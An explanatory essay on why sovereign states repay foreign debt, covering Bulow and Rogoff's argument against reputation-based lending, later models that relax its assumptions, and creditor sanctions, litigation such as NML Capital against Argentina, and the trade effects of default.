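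Those investors must also keep their promises, and the state's deposits must remain safe after it defaults. The theorem therefore assumes that courts can force a bank to pay a state but cannot force the state to pay the bank. Real courts also have more power over banks than over states, though the difference is smaller. But courts strong enough to protect a defaulting state's deposits might also help its creditors seize them. Bulow and Rogoff exclude this possibility in their definition of a reputation contract, because the power to seize deposits would give creditors a direct sanction.

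The value of the country's income, W, must be finite. At 5% interest, a country whose income grows by 2% a year for ever has a W of 35 times its current income. If its income grew by 5% or more, W would have no limit, and the country could in principle pay every old debt with a new loan and never make a net repayment. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017), in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks*, show why the proof needs this condition. Without uncertainty, the state gains by defaulting when the present value of its debt reaches its final peak, because from then on it repays more than it borrows overall. A debt that the state rolls over for ever has no such peak, but its present value never shrinks towards zero. If W is finite, the present value of the country's remaining income does shrink towards zero, so the debt would eventually be larger than all the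 income left to pay it.

Finally, the state must be able to buy assets whose payouts depend on the same events as the payments on its loan. If lenders would excuse a debtor after a harvest failure, the state must be able to buy insurance against harvest failures. Bloise and colleagues extend the theorem to states that cannot insure every risk, but only under a stronger condition on the value of income. When that condition fails, a state may repay to keep insurance that only borrowing provides.

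### The limits that Bulow and Rogoff concede

The assumption most open to doubt is that a country can insure against every shock. Lenders might all see that a country has had bad luck even though nobody could prove it in court. They could then informally ease its repayments, while no insurer would write a policy. Bulow and Rogoff find this implausible as a basis for large loans, because they doubt that an event could be plain to many competing lenders and yet impossible to put in a contract. Much of a small country's risk also comes from abroad, through commodity prices or demand for its exports, and it can hedge such risks on world markets. Seasonal swings in income are predictable, so a country needs only a deposit to deal with them.

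In the published version, Bulow and Rogoff are more cautious and call this an empirical question. They note that export prices and world interest rates played a large part in the debt restructurings of the 1980s and the repudiations of the 1930s, and that countries can insure against both. But they add that Mexico seems to have received help after its mid-1980s earthquake. A disaster of that kind is harder to hedge with foreign assets. If the available assets can hedge most but not all of a country's shocks, reputation could support some lending, though Bulow and Rogoff expect the amount to be quite limited.

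Private information is a more serious gap, and Bulow and Rogoff acknowledge that Theorem 1 does not apply directly to it. Suppose that investors can see a country's output but not how much it invests. A default might lead them to suspect that it has invested less than they had thought. Insurers would then expect lower future output and charge the defaulter more than before. Bulow and Rogoff conjecture that their result would still hold, but only with further assumptions about what investors believe after a default. They also suspect that the leaders of a typical poor country know no more about the shocks to its economy than its main lenders do, which would make the gap less important in practice. Their suspicion seems more plausible for world prices than for a government's own investment plans.

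Bulow and Rogoff also consider lenders who think there is a small chance that a government will always repay because it feels morally obliged to. A selfish government could then imitate an honest one for a while, but it would repudiate the debt once D/W reached its highest value, for the same reason as in the proof. Bulow and Rogoff conjecture, but do not prove, that a small chance of honesty can explain at most a very small loan.

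Bulow and Rogoff reject the assumption, made in some models, that a country can buy foreign machinery only with new loans and not with its reserves or export earnings. They do so because what a country can buy normally depends on how much money it has, not on where the money came from. If the assumption held, the country would have to stay on good terms with lenders to get the machinery it needs.

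Bulow and Rogoff's concession that has mattered most is that a default might damage a country's reputation with its trading partners or allies as well as with its lenders. They imagine countries that keep tariffs low by mutual restraint. A default, like a tariff increase, would set off a costly trade war, and fear of that war could give a country enough reason to repay to support loans. They treat this as a case of Theorem 2, in which the cost of the trade war limits the debt.

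This stretches the idea of a direct sanction a long way. Even if creditors had no legal rights and no influence over their governments, the debtor would still suffer because other countries trusted it less. In their published abstract, Bulow and Rogoff nevertheless conclude that direct sanctions must support lending to small countries. Cole and Kehoe, writing for the Minneapolis Fed, agree that a reputation for repaying loans cannot support debt by itself, but they reject the claim that only sanctions can. They credit Bulow and Rogoff with having seen the exception.

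Cole and Kehoe (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, limit the result to cases where a state's only relationship with others is its debt and it can earn the market return on savings abroad whatever it has done in the past. A government that needs foreign companies, allies or trading partners to trust its word does not meet the first condition, even if foreign banks would take its deposits.

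## Under what conditions does reputation work after all?

One reply to Bulow and Rogoff is that a state that defaults could lose its credit and also the trust of people who rely on its other promises. Foreign companies drill for oil because they trust the government not to seize the wells, and citizens open shops expecting taxes to stay near the promised rate. Other replies question whether a defaulter can save safely, whether its leaders would want to, and whether deposits can do everything that a loan does.

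### Trust that carries over

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, call a reputation partial if a government's conduct in one area affects trust only in that area. With a general reputation, a breach in one relationship lowers trust in others. Like Bulow and Rogoff, they let a defaulter deposit its money safely abroad at the market rate, but they drop the assumption that it loses only loans.

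Take the government that borrows 1 every other year for a project and owes 1.05 a year later. Suppose it also runs a second project every year, in which people work first and trust the government to pay them afterwards. They produce 0.273, the government owes them 0.21, and it keeps the remaining 0.063. If it breaks its promise to either the bankers or the workers, neither group ever deals with it again. A government that means to cheat will therefore cheat both at once. Write b for the loan, F for the wages due and S for the yearly surplus from the second project. The government keeps its promises if

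(1 + i)b + F ≤ δS / (1 − δ).

With 5% interest and a discount factor of 1/1.05, the right-hand side is 20 times the surplus, or 1.26, which equals the left-hand side, 1.05 + 0.21. A second project about a fifth the size of the first is therefore just large enough to secure the whole loan. After a default the government could still finance its investments from deposits, as Bulow and Rogoff showed, but its deposits would not make anyone willing to work on trust. With 10% interest and a discount factor of 1/1.10, the same surplus is worth only 0.63 and can secure a repayment of 0.42.

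The workers can stand for anyone who commits effort or money before the government has to keep its promise, such as an oil company relying on a tax rate. Taken literally, the example has a weakness, because a defaulter could pay wages in advance, which would serve the same purpose here as a deposit does for a loan. Paying in advance is much harder for a promise not to seize an oil field, or for an ally's help in a war.

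The second relationship also has to last. In their article for the Minneapolis Fed, Cole and Kehoe distinguish relationships with enduring benefits, where good conduct always has substantial future value, from those with transient benefits, where that value eventually disappears. Borrowing from a second group of bankers doesn't help, because it doubles both what the state gains by defaulting and what it loses. Building a single space station with another country doesn't help either, because the need for cooperation ends when the station is finished.

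*Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits* (Cole and Kehoe, 1994) models two countries that pump oil from a shared pool. Each can pump slowly, at one barrel per period, or fast, at two, and some oil is lost if they pump more than two barrels in total. Both gain over time by pumping slowly. But when two barrels are left, each gets one barrel if both pump slowly, while a country that pumps fast against a slow partner gets two-thirds of the oil recovered, or 1.2 barrels if a tenth is lost. Both therefore pump fast at the end, so neither has anything to lose by pumping fast in the period before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Linking the oil to a loan doesn't help, because the loan unravels in the same way.

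### Why would anyone link a default to other promises?

Cole and Kehoe admit that their first model does not explain the link. If bankers and workers both expect the other group to react, the threat works and the government can borrow. But there is also an equilibrium in which workers care only about whether the government pays workers, and then nobody lends. Cole and Kehoe point out that Bulow and Rogoff's own example of a default that sets off a trade war has the same gap, since it does not explain why one should follow the other.

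They fill the gap by assuming that lenders and workers see a slight chance that the government is "honest", meaning that it would suffer greatly from breaking any contract. A government that breaks one contract proves to everyone at once that it is not honest. The relationships in this version end at a known date, so nobody will trust a government known to be selfish, because it would cheat in the last period, therefore in the one before, and so on. A selfish government that wants to keep the workers' trust therefore has to repay its lenders too.

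With the numbers above and only the workers to consider, a selfish government is certain to pay until the last 17 years if there is a 1% chance that it is honest, and until the last 52 years if the chance is one in a million. In those final years a selfish government sometimes cheats, so each promise it keeps makes people more confident that it is honest. Bankers have to stop lending somewhat earlier, but the number of years without lending does not grow with the length of the relationship. Before lending stops, a government that is patient enough can borrow as much as if it could bind itself to repay. But if the loan is the only relationship, a chance of honesty close to zero supports practically no debt, which bears out Bulow and Rogoff's guess about honest governments.

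The result depends on what people are unsure about. In 1994 Cole and Kehoe conceded that other kinds of doubt could make the link disappear. In 1997 they argued more confidently that lending survives as long as one possible type of government hates breaking both kinds of contract. But a shopkeeper who sees the government refuse to pay foreign banks might decide that it puts its own citizens first, and trust it more.

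Cole and Kehoe's historical example is Peru. President Alan García took office in 1985 and immediately limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports. He also revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies and eventually nationalised one of them. Capital flight accelerated, even though lower debt payments meant the government needed less revenue. Cole and Kehoe conclude that García had damaged his reputation for respecting property and contracts in general. The case is good evidence that distrust can spread, but weak evidence that a default alone spreads it, because investors may have been reacting to the broken oil contracts.

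The same idea could explain why states keep other costly promises. In the Minneapolis Fed article, the United States honours a fishing treaty with Canada that has turned out badly, partly because a breach might make Japan doubt American defence commitments.

### When lenders are unsure what kind of government they face

Lenders' doubts about a government can also matter without a second relationship, if those doubts are more than very small. Eaton (1996), in *Sovereign Debt, Reputation, and Credit Terms*, assumes that lenders cannot tell normal borrowers from good ones, whose output a lender could destroy at no cost after a default. Normal borrowers then have a reason to pass for good ones. But Eaton does not let a defaulter save, so, as Cole and Kehoe note, he does not answer Bulow and Rogoff's challenge.

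Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, drop the assumption that every government is free to default. In their model, a government switches over time between a commitment type, which cannot default, and an opportunistic type, which can. Lenders cannot see which type it is. The government is also relatively impatient, so it has little desire to build up savings.

An opportunistic government borrows exactly as a committed one would, because any difference would reveal that it is opportunistic. It defaults at some random time. Lenders then know it was opportunistic, but they also know that it may since have changed, so they start lending again in small amounts. Each further period without a default improves its reputation.

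Suppose, for example, that lenders think there is an even chance that the government is committed, and that an opportunistic one has a 20% chance of defaulting in any year and would then pay nothing. The overall chance of default is 10%, so lenders charge nearly 17%, as in the earlier example with a safe rate of 5%. If the year passes without a default, and the government's type can't change, the chance that it is committed rises from 50% to about 56%. The next year's rate falls to about 15%.

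In Amador and Phelan's model, a country's debt and the price of its bonds rise with the time since its last default until the country "graduates". After that, another year without default no longer improves its terms. In their companion paper, *Reputation and Partial Default*, governments can also default on only part of what they owe.

Governments can still carry debt in this model, although an opportunistic one pays old bonds with money from new ones and never pays out more than it receives. Amador and Phelan found in an earlier version of the paper that only a committed government makes net repayments. Their model therefore explains how an untrustworthy government can borrow and why its credit recovers after a default. It does not explain why some governments cannot default, which is the original puzzle for a selfish state.

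### Banks that might keep the deposit

Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts can make a foreign bank pay a state but cannot make the state pay the bank. In Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), nobody can force anyone to pay, and nobody can store income from one year to the next. The state that planned to default and deposit 0.1905 abroad therefore can't count on the bank to give the money back.

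A bank might return a state's deposit for the sake of future business. Kletzer and Wright show why a defaulter cannot count on this. Suppose the state has cheated lender A and turns to lender B.

- If the state pays B first, B keeps the money, because B expects to gain nothing from later dealings with this state.
- If B pays first, a year will come when the state has to repay B. In that year A can offer to take the state back for a smaller payment. The state accepts and cheats B.

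B foresees this and never lends. Kletzer and Wright call the arrangement "cheat the cheater" and mention that the economic historian Avner Greif found something similar among the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants.

Kletzer and Wright also repair a weakness in Eaton and Gersovitz's threat of permanent exclusion. After a default, the state and its lender could both gain by starting again, so neither would want to carry out the threat. In the repaired version, the lender suspends payments only until the state makes a payment large enough to give the lender all the gains from resuming. The suspension may last only one period, but it is as bad for the state as permanent exclusion because the state gives up everything it would gain by coming back.

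The old debt ceilings therefore apply again. The state whose income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8, with a discount factor of 1/1.05, can again borrow about 0.3 if no bank will honour its deposits and it cannot store income.

Kletzer and Wright work out how patient a more typical borrower must be. They take a country whose output varies by 4%, the Latin American average in the 1980s, and whose coefficient of relative risk aversion is four. It can partly smooth its consumption if its discount factor is above 0.92, and fully smooth it from 0.96. With risk aversion of three, the thresholds rise to 0.955 and 0.978, which an impatient government would not meet.

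The model fits several features of sovereign lending. Loans to developing countries are usually short and often renegotiated, and insurance contracts between states and foreigners are rare. Insurance requires the insurer to make payments it would rather avoid, and it will not make them if nobody can force it to. According to Kletzer and Wright, a written loan contract is useful even where no court will enforce it, because other lenders can see from it who already has a claim on the state and stay away.

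However, their central assumption is a poor description of most banking today, since courts in New York and London make banks pay their depositors. A state can also store gold at home, which was enough to make default the better choice in the example with alternating incomes. The model applies better to a state with reason to fear that foreign governments would freeze its deposits, but that threat is close to a direct sanction.

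### Interest rates low enough to roll debt over

Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, still let a country that defaults save safely at the market return. They drop the assumption that the country's future income has a finite present value, an assumption that fails when interest rates are no higher than long-run growth.

Suppose income grows by 3% a year and interest is also 3%. Lenders let the state owe up to 20 this year, 20.6 next year, and so on, with the limit growing at the interest rate. A state that owes 20 can borrow 20 to pay it, and will owe 20.6 next year, which is the new limit. It never has to pay anything out of its own income.

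If the state wants to put 5 aside for a bad year, it borrows only 15 this time and owes 15.45 next year. It can then borrow 20.6, repay the 15.45 and have 5.15 left to spend. If it defaulted on the 20 instead and deposited 5, it would also have 5.15. A state at its limit therefore gains nothing by defaulting, however it plans to save. A state below its limit does worse by defaulting, because with 15.45 due, for example, it would escape that debt but lose the right to borrow 20.6.

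This is why Hellwig and Lorenzoni find that the debt limit must let the borrower exactly roll over what it owes. If the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, such a limit eventually outgrows the country's remaining income, so the only limit that works is zero, as in Bulow and Rogoff's result. Hellwig and Lorenzoni say in an early draft that whether reputation can support debt thus depends on the interest rate relative to the growth rate. Cole and Kehoe credit Ernst Mohr with a related result from 1991, in which a government keeps paying old creditors with new creditors' money.

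American experience suggests that low rates are not unusual. *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (Blanchard 2019) found that the interest rate on American public debt had been below the growth rate on average and in most decades. But the repayment that puzzles economists is that of poorer states, which usually pay more to borrow and have to make net payments in years when nobody will roll over their loans.

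Debt of this kind is also fragile. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that it supports the same outcomes as a rational bubble, an asset that people buy only because they expect others to buy it later. Each lender lends because it expects the next one to lend. If lenders come to expect that interest rates will stay above the growth rate, or that others will stop lending, the state would have to repay from its own income and would do better to default. World interest rates contributed to the debt crisis of the 1980s, which suggests that low rates cannot explain repayment in all the years in which states have repaid.

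### Governments that would spend the savings

A state that plans to default and rely on its deposits instead of loans needs governments that will build up those deposits and leave them unspent. Amador (2004), in *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, argues that political uncertainty makes this unlikely, because a government that may soon lose office has little reason to save money that its rivals will spend. The country then cannot replace loans with savings, so losing access to credit hurts it.

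Suppose that income again alternates between 1.2 and 0.8, that two parties have an even chance of holding office each year, and that each values only the money it spends itself. With logarithmic utility, a discount factor of 0.95 and 5% interest, a party in office after a default saves nothing, even in a good year. Consumption then swings with income, as it did for Eaton and Gersovitz's excluded state, and each party will repay a loan of up to about 0.20 to avoid these swings. A stable government with the same discount factor would save after a default, so lenders would lend it nothing.

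Political instability helps the country borrow only up to a point. With three equally strong parties, each expects to be in office only one year in three, so it cares less about future loans, and the ceiling on borrowing falls to about 0.12.

This simple form of the argument has a gap. If rival parties can count on one another to repay foreigners, they should also be able to count on one another to save. Saving even looks like the easier promise to keep, since the party in office gives up 0.19 in a good year by saving and 0.21 by repaying. Repayment is secure only if a default also ends any understanding between the parties about savings.

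Short-sighted governments are fairly common. *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) finds that governments in badly distorted political systems are slow to reduce their foreign debt because they want to spend now. But many governments build up large reserves abroad, so Amador's explanation cannot apply to every borrower.

*Why Might the Old Want to Honor Sovereign Debt?* (Gonzalez-Eiras, 2026) reports that older people are more likely to favour repayment, which also seems odd because they have fewer years left to benefit from the country's good credit. Before Greece's 2015 referendum, 55.1% of voters aged 65 and over supported the creditors' programme, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24. In a survey of nearly 2,000 Argentines that Gonzalez-Eiras commissioned in 2019, people aged 60 and over were about ten percentage points less likely to support default.

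In his model, people live for two periods and care nothing about later generations. A good year tempts the country to default, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's model. To keep enough voters in favour of repayment, the agreement with lenders lets both generations consume more immediately and promises the young more when they are old. They would lose that later consumption if the country defaulted, so in old age they may favour repayment even though they will never need another loan. He calculates that this arrangement can support a debt of about 42% of a year's GDP, assuming only moderate risk aversion and no loss of output after default.

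That is a large amount for a model of exclusion, and it counts against the view that short horizons must destroy a state's interest in its credit. But Gonzalez-Eiras assumes that a defaulter can neither borrow nor save abroad, so his model doesn't answer the deposit argument. He also cautions that the Argentine survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of having grown up in a particular period.

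### Shocks that deposits cannot cover

Bulow and Rogoff conceded that reputation could support some debt if a state could not insure itself against every risk. By Cole and Kehoe's account, Wolfgang Pesendorfer found in 1992 that this may hold even if the world's financial markets offer assets for every kind of risk. If a government can hold only positive amounts of each asset, it may still have to bear some risk, and wanting to avoid this may be reason enough to repay.

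The restriction matters because hedging often means making a promise. A coffee exporter can protect itself against a fall in prices by agreeing now to sell next year's crop at a fixed price. But if coffee becomes more expensive, it has to give up the difference, and a state that has just defaulted may find nobody who trusts it to do that. It has to buy an option instead, paid for in full at the start, and such options may not be available for every crop or for enough years ahead. Bulow and Rogoff are right that world markets trade commodity risks, but a defaulter cannot use all of those markets.

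So a state may repay to keep insurance that only lenders provide, as Bloise and colleagues also found. How much debt this secures depends on how well savings can replace that insurance. In the example with incomes of 110, 80 and 40, a state that defaults in a good year keeps the 70 it owed. If no one will sell it insurance, it can save the 70 and use 60 of it to get through a disaster. It would need its lenders only if further bad years came before it had rebuilt its savings. Reputation can therefore secure more debt when disasters are large or come close together, and rather little when a modest reserve would be enough.

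### Which conditions fit real states?

The most realistic change to Bulow and Rogoff's assumptions is to recognize that states have lasting relationships besides debt. Nearly every government wants investment and reliable allies, and it cannot get either by saving money abroad. It is uncertain whether foreign companies or allies take a default as evidence of how the government will treat them. They may not if they already know the government well, or if they see that it defaulted because it had no money. General reputation is therefore a strong reason to repay when a default would look like a choice to break promises, but a weaker one when it would look like bad luck.

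Incomplete insurance and lenders' uncertainty about governments are also realistic assumptions, but neither seems likely to support large net repayments by a state that cares only about itself. Unstable politics probably matters for some borrowers, while low interest rates matter most for rich ones. The assumption that foreign banks would keep a defaulter's money is the least plausible for an ordinary debtor.

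A state with poor insurance, quarrelling parties and an oil industry that depends on foreign companies may repay a debt because the losses from default add up, even if none of these reasons would be enough on its own.

| Assumption dropped | Why the state repays | Does positive debt survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Default costs only credit | Investors, workers or allies would stop trusting it | Yes, if those relationships last and people link them to the debt |
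| Every government is free to default | An opportunistic government imitates a committed one | Yes, but only committed governments make net repayments |
| Foreign banks must honour deposits | No new partner would keep faith with a defaulter | Yes, if the state cannot store enough at home |
| Interest rates exceed growth | It can pay old loans with new ones indefinitely | Yes, while lenders expect others to go on lending |
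| Governments will save after a default | Rivals would spend the savings, so the country needs credit | Yes, if governments still value future loans enough |
| Prepaid contracts cover every shock | Lenders give protection that it cannot buy elsewhere | Yes, up to the value of that protection |

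## What can creditors do to a defaulter, and how much trade does it lose?

A state's exports pass through foreign ports, banks and courts. Bulow and Rogoff think states repay more because of this exposure than because of reputation. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, creditors can seize a country's cargoes abroad or force it to trade by roundabout routes. Both sides lose if trade stops, so they bargain over how much the country must pay for creditors to leave its trade alone.

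### Bargaining over a crop

Suppose a country grows a crop each year that is worth 30 if its own people eat it and 100 if it sells it abroad, so the gain from trade is 70. The country already owes its banks more than it will ever pay. If it exports the crop without a deal with them, seizures and detours cost it 80 of the 100. The banks and the government take turns proposing how to split the 100. Until they agree, the crop slowly rots in port and nobody gets any money.

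The side that loses less by waiting gets the larger share. Suppose the crop loses 5% of its value a year, the banks could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and the government discounts the future at 10% a year. The banks therefore lose 10% a year by waiting, and the government loses 15%. In the model, each side's share is proportional to the other side's rate of loss, so the banks get 15/25 of the revenue, or 60, and the country keeps 40. They agree at once because both can work out how the bargaining would go, and the banks never seize anything.

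The banks can sign a binding contract not to seize the crop, but the government cannot make a binding promise not to ask for better terms next year. It will therefore never pay more than 60 a year. At 5% interest, 60 a year for ever is worth 1,200, so banks that foresee this lend no more than that. If the debt on paper later grows to 2,000, the country still pays 60 a year, and the debt is worth 60 cents on the dollar. Cancelling 500 of it would not reduce the payments, because the remaining 1,500 would still be more than 1,200.

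Prices like this were common in the 1980s. In July 1987 the investment bank Salomon Brothers listed bids of 55 cents on the dollar for Brazil's debt and 11 cents for Peru's. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that forgiving 10% or 20% of such debts would probably help the debtors very little.

The country has two other options that can limit what it pays. It can eat the crop, so the banks cannot get more than the gain from trade. It can also export without a deal and accept the losses, so they cannot get more than those losses. In general, the banks' share of export revenue is

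q = min[(γ + ρ)/(2γ + ρ + i), (P − 1)/P, β].

γ is the rate at which the crop spoils, ρ is the government's discount rate and i is the world interest rate. P is the crop's value abroad divided by its value at home, and β is the share of revenue that the country loses if it exports without a deal. The debt is worth at most q times yearly export revenue, divided by i. The table varies two of the example's numbers and keeps export revenue at 100.

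| Crop's value at home | Loss from exporting without a deal | Yearly payment | Most the debt can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 300 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Bulow and Rogoff assume that the government is more impatient than the banks, so the bargaining term is always above one half. Estimates of the harm creditors can do are much lower. Peruvian officials thought that evading sanctions after a total default would cost 10% to 15% of the value of their country's trade. With numbers like these, the threatened harm sets the limit on the payment, and the government can't bargain it down any further.

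Even modest harm to trade could motivate substantial repayment. Bulow and Rogoff calculated that losing 9% of the value of their trade, or less than 3% of their output, would cost Argentina, Brazil and Mexico more than paying 5% of their foreign debt each year. Rerouting trade to avoid creditors would also have been hard. Industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of Mexico's trade, and large loans usually came from groups that included banks from each of the borrower's main trading partners.

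Surprisingly, a higher world interest rate strengthens the debtor's bargaining position in the model. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% in the first example, the banks become keener to get their money out and invest it elsewhere. The yearly payment falls from 60 to about 54, and the most the debt can be worth falls from 1,200 to about 670. Defaults become more common when world interest rates rise, usually because, people say, the burden on debtors is heavier. Bulow and Rogoff suggest that debtors' better bargaining position may be part of the reason.

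Foreign companies that trade with the debtor would also lose if the talks broke down. The banks and the debtor can exploit this to get money from taxpayers in the creditor countries, for instance through larger loans from international agencies or tax breaks for the banks. In a 2015 World Economic Forum column, Bulow and Rogoff saw the same kind of bargaining in the Greek crisis, with the IMF and German taxpayers as the third parties.

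### Gunboats and financial control

Creditors once had stronger ways to collect. Britain and France intervened in Egypt and Turkey in the nineteenth century, and the United States intervened in debt crises in five Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1902 and 1930. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) examines such measures between 1870 and 1913. It uses "supersanctions" to mean gunboat diplomacy and "fiscal house arrest", in which foreigners took control of some of a defaulter's public finances.

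They found that after a supersanction, countries managed their budgets better and spent no more time in default, and the estimated risk of default on their new bonds fell sharply. But Schumacher and colleagues note that bondholders often asked their governments to intervene and, apart from a few prominent cases, usually failed to persuade them.

The results show that outside control worked where governments imposed it, but they are weaker evidence that fear of it made other states pay. When foreign officials collect a country's customs duties and pass the money to bondholders, the country is no longer choosing to repay.

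### How creditors learned to use the courts

American and British law stopped giving states complete immunity in the 1970s, but creditors learned only gradually what they could achieve by suing. In 1982 Allied Bank refused to join a restructuring of Costa Rica's debt and sued. It eventually won on appeal in New York, but the American government pressed it to accept the same terms as the other banks. In 1992 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Weltover* that creditors could sue a state over bonds it had sold on international markets.

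Investment funds then began to buy defaulted debt cheaply and sue for the full amount. The Dart family held $1.4 billion of Brazilian debt and refused to join Brazil's restructuring. After a judgment in the family's favour, Brazil paid part of the overdue interest, and the family sold its holdings at a large profit. An old legal rule against buying debt mainly to sue over it could have ruined this business, but American courts weakened it, and after lobbying by hedge funds it had effectively disappeared by 2004.

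Schumacher and colleagues found 158 legal disputes between creditors and 34 defaulting states from 1976 to 2010, using more than 10,000 pages of court records. They counted all of one creditor's suits against a state as a single dispute and left out small private investors. About 5% of debt restructurings led to a lawsuit in the 1980s, compared with between 30% and 50% after 2000.

The suits also became longer and more aggressive. Suits from the 1990s lasted 4.6 years on average, and those from the 2000s more than 7.8 years. Funds tried to seize assets in 56% of their cases, compared with 28% for other creditors. Creditors obtained full payment under a judgment in only 10 of the 158 disputes, but courts rejected the claim in only 14. The two sides settled out of court in 85 cases, as one would expect from Bulow and Rogoff's model.

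### NML Capital against Argentina

The best-known dispute began with Argentina's default in 2001. In 2005 the government offered to exchange its defaulted bonds for new ones worth about 75% less. Most creditors accepted, but some refused and sued. The largest of them was NML Capital, a subsidiary of the American hedge fund Elliott, with claims of more than $600 million before interest.

NML and other creditors first tried to seize Argentina's property, including central-bank assets, a naval ship called the *Libertad*, a stake in a satellite-launch company and dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe. Most of these attempts failed in court, but they were a nuisance to the government.

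Elliott had already found a better method in a dispute with Peru. Sovereign bonds usually contain a *pari passu* clause, which promises that the debt will rank equally with the state's other debts. Elliott argued that Peru therefore could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring without paying Elliott too. In September 2000 Elliott blocked an interest payment Peru was about to make. Peru would have defaulted on all its restructured bonds if it had kept fighting, so it quickly paid Elliott about $58 million.

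NML made the same argument in New York. In December 2011 the court ruled that Argentina had to treat NML's bonds at least as well as its other debts. Two months later, it clarified that the order also bound anyone who helped Argentina pay the holders of the new bonds. Argentina paid those bondholders through Bank of New York Mellon, which could no longer pass the money on. An appeals court upheld the order in October 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014.

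Argentina defaulted again in July 2014, this time because it could not get money to creditors it wanted to pay. In 2016 a new government under Mauricio Macri paid more than $10 billion to settle with the creditors who had held out. That April, Argentina sold its first international bond in 14 years.

The court made it impossible for Argentina to pay its other creditors or borrow in New York until it paid NML, but never took the money by force. Blocking these transactions gives creditors power over a state that wants to pay most of its debts or borrow again. A state that repudiated all its debts and needed no new loans would have no payments to block.

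Figures collected by Schumacher and colleagues suggest that Argentina was not unique. Governments in developing countries sold bonds abroad in about 14% of ordinary years. In the 140 cases where a government faced an attempt to seize its assets during a year, it sold bonds only twice. Such attempts were associated with a fall of 24 percentage points in the chance of borrowing abroad through bonds or loans, after allowing for default itself and for economic and political conditions.

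Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015), in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*, found that creditors sue more often after large restructurings and heavy losses. Those events could make other lenders wary even without a lawsuit. But the link between lawsuits and lost borrowing remains after allowing for the size of the haircut, and lawsuits against a government did not predict whether the country's private companies could borrow abroad. Both findings make it more likely that the lawsuits themselves kept governments out of the market.

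### The law's response and later cases

Governments have limited some of these tactics. A British law of 2010 banned creditor lawsuits against poor countries that receive official debt relief. Many bonds now have collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders impose a restructuring on the rest. By 2016, about 75% of new sovereign bonds in emerging markets had stronger clauses that can combine votes across several bonds. A fund can still sometimes buy enough of a bond to defeat the vote, and older bonds have weaker clauses or none.

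Some lawsuits have obstructed trade directly, as in Bulow and Rogoff's model. Creditors holding less than $500 million of the Republic of Congo's debt blocked the country's oil exports for years. Venezuela also sold most of its oil abroad. Until mid-2017 it kept paying its bondholders in full, even though its people lacked food and medicine and it was already in default to most other creditors. According to press reports, the government feared that bondholders would seize its oil shipments.

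Venezuela stopped paying its bondholders later that year. Its creditors went after Citgo, an American oil refiner that belonged to Venezuela's state oil company. In November 2025 a federal judge in Delaware approved the sale of Citgo's parent company to an affiliate of Elliott for about $5.9 billion, which was to go to some of these creditors. The sale also needed permission from the US Treasury. Few states own a foreign company of that size, so most defaulters have much less to lose this way.

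### What happens to trade after a default

If creditors punish defaulters by obstructing their trade, trade should fall after a default. Andrew Rose (2005) tested this in *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts*, using data on more than 150 countries over 50 years. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. He counted debt renegotiations in the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, as a sign of default. For around 15 years after a renegotiation, trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8% a year lower than the model would otherwise predict.

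The debtor keeps the goods it did not export and the money it did not spend on imports, so it loses less than the full value of the missing trade. Suppose its trade with its creditors is normally worth 100 a year, and it gains a fifth of that. An 8% fall in this trade then costs it 1.6 a year. At 5% interest, 15 years of such losses are worth about 17 today, or two months' trade with its creditors. A loss of that size could be enough to make a debtor repay some debt, but much less than many defaulters have owed.

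Rose's result also doesn't explain why trade fell. Countries often default during a recession, when they can afford fewer imports anyway, and a gravity model may not fully account for this. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, reasoned that if creditors were imposing sanctions, the debtor's trade should fall more with creditor countries than with others. They found that it did not. They also found little evidence that the major creditor countries were punishing defaulters together. They conclude that the results contradict the trade-sanctions theory.

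Trade credit could explain a fall in trade with everyone. An exporter usually has to ship its goods before the buyer pays, and it may know little about a buyer on another continent. A bank can solve this problem with a letter of credit, a promise to pay the exporter once the goods have shipped. Banks also lend to importers for the weeks or months before they can sell the goods. If foreign banks withdraw these services from a country in default, its companies find it harder to buy from any country, including those owed nothing.

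Trade credit falls by an estimated 30% to 50% after a default. If an importer has to pay three months earlier and borrows at 12% a year, its goods cost about 3% more. Some importers cannot raise the cash at all. Bolivia and Peru lost much of their short-term trade credit when they confronted their creditors in the 1980s. President Corazon Aquino of the Philippines said the threat of losing trade credit had forced her government to sign a debt agreement. A government with large foreign reserves can pay for imports in cash for a while, which may be one reason heavily indebted states hold reserves instead of using them to pay off debt.

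Banks may withdraw trade credit out of caution rather than to punish the defaulter, because they doubt that a company in a country without foreign currency will be able to pay them. The debtor suffers the same loss either way, so the fear of losing trade credit can make it repay. But when banks withdraw credit out of caution, creditors cannot offer to restore it in return for payment, as they can offer to lift a seizure. Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model therefore fits deliberate withdrawal better.

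### Threats that creditors rarely carry out

Outright trade sanctions against defaulters are rare, but Bulow and Rogoff argue that the threat of them can make states repay without being carried out. In their model, both sides know what they would lose if they failed to agree, so they settle and trade continues. A successful threat would therefore not show up in the trade figures, which weakens the test by Martinez and Sandleris as evidence against this view. Their test does rule out sanctions by creditor countries as the main cause of the fall in trade that Rose measured.

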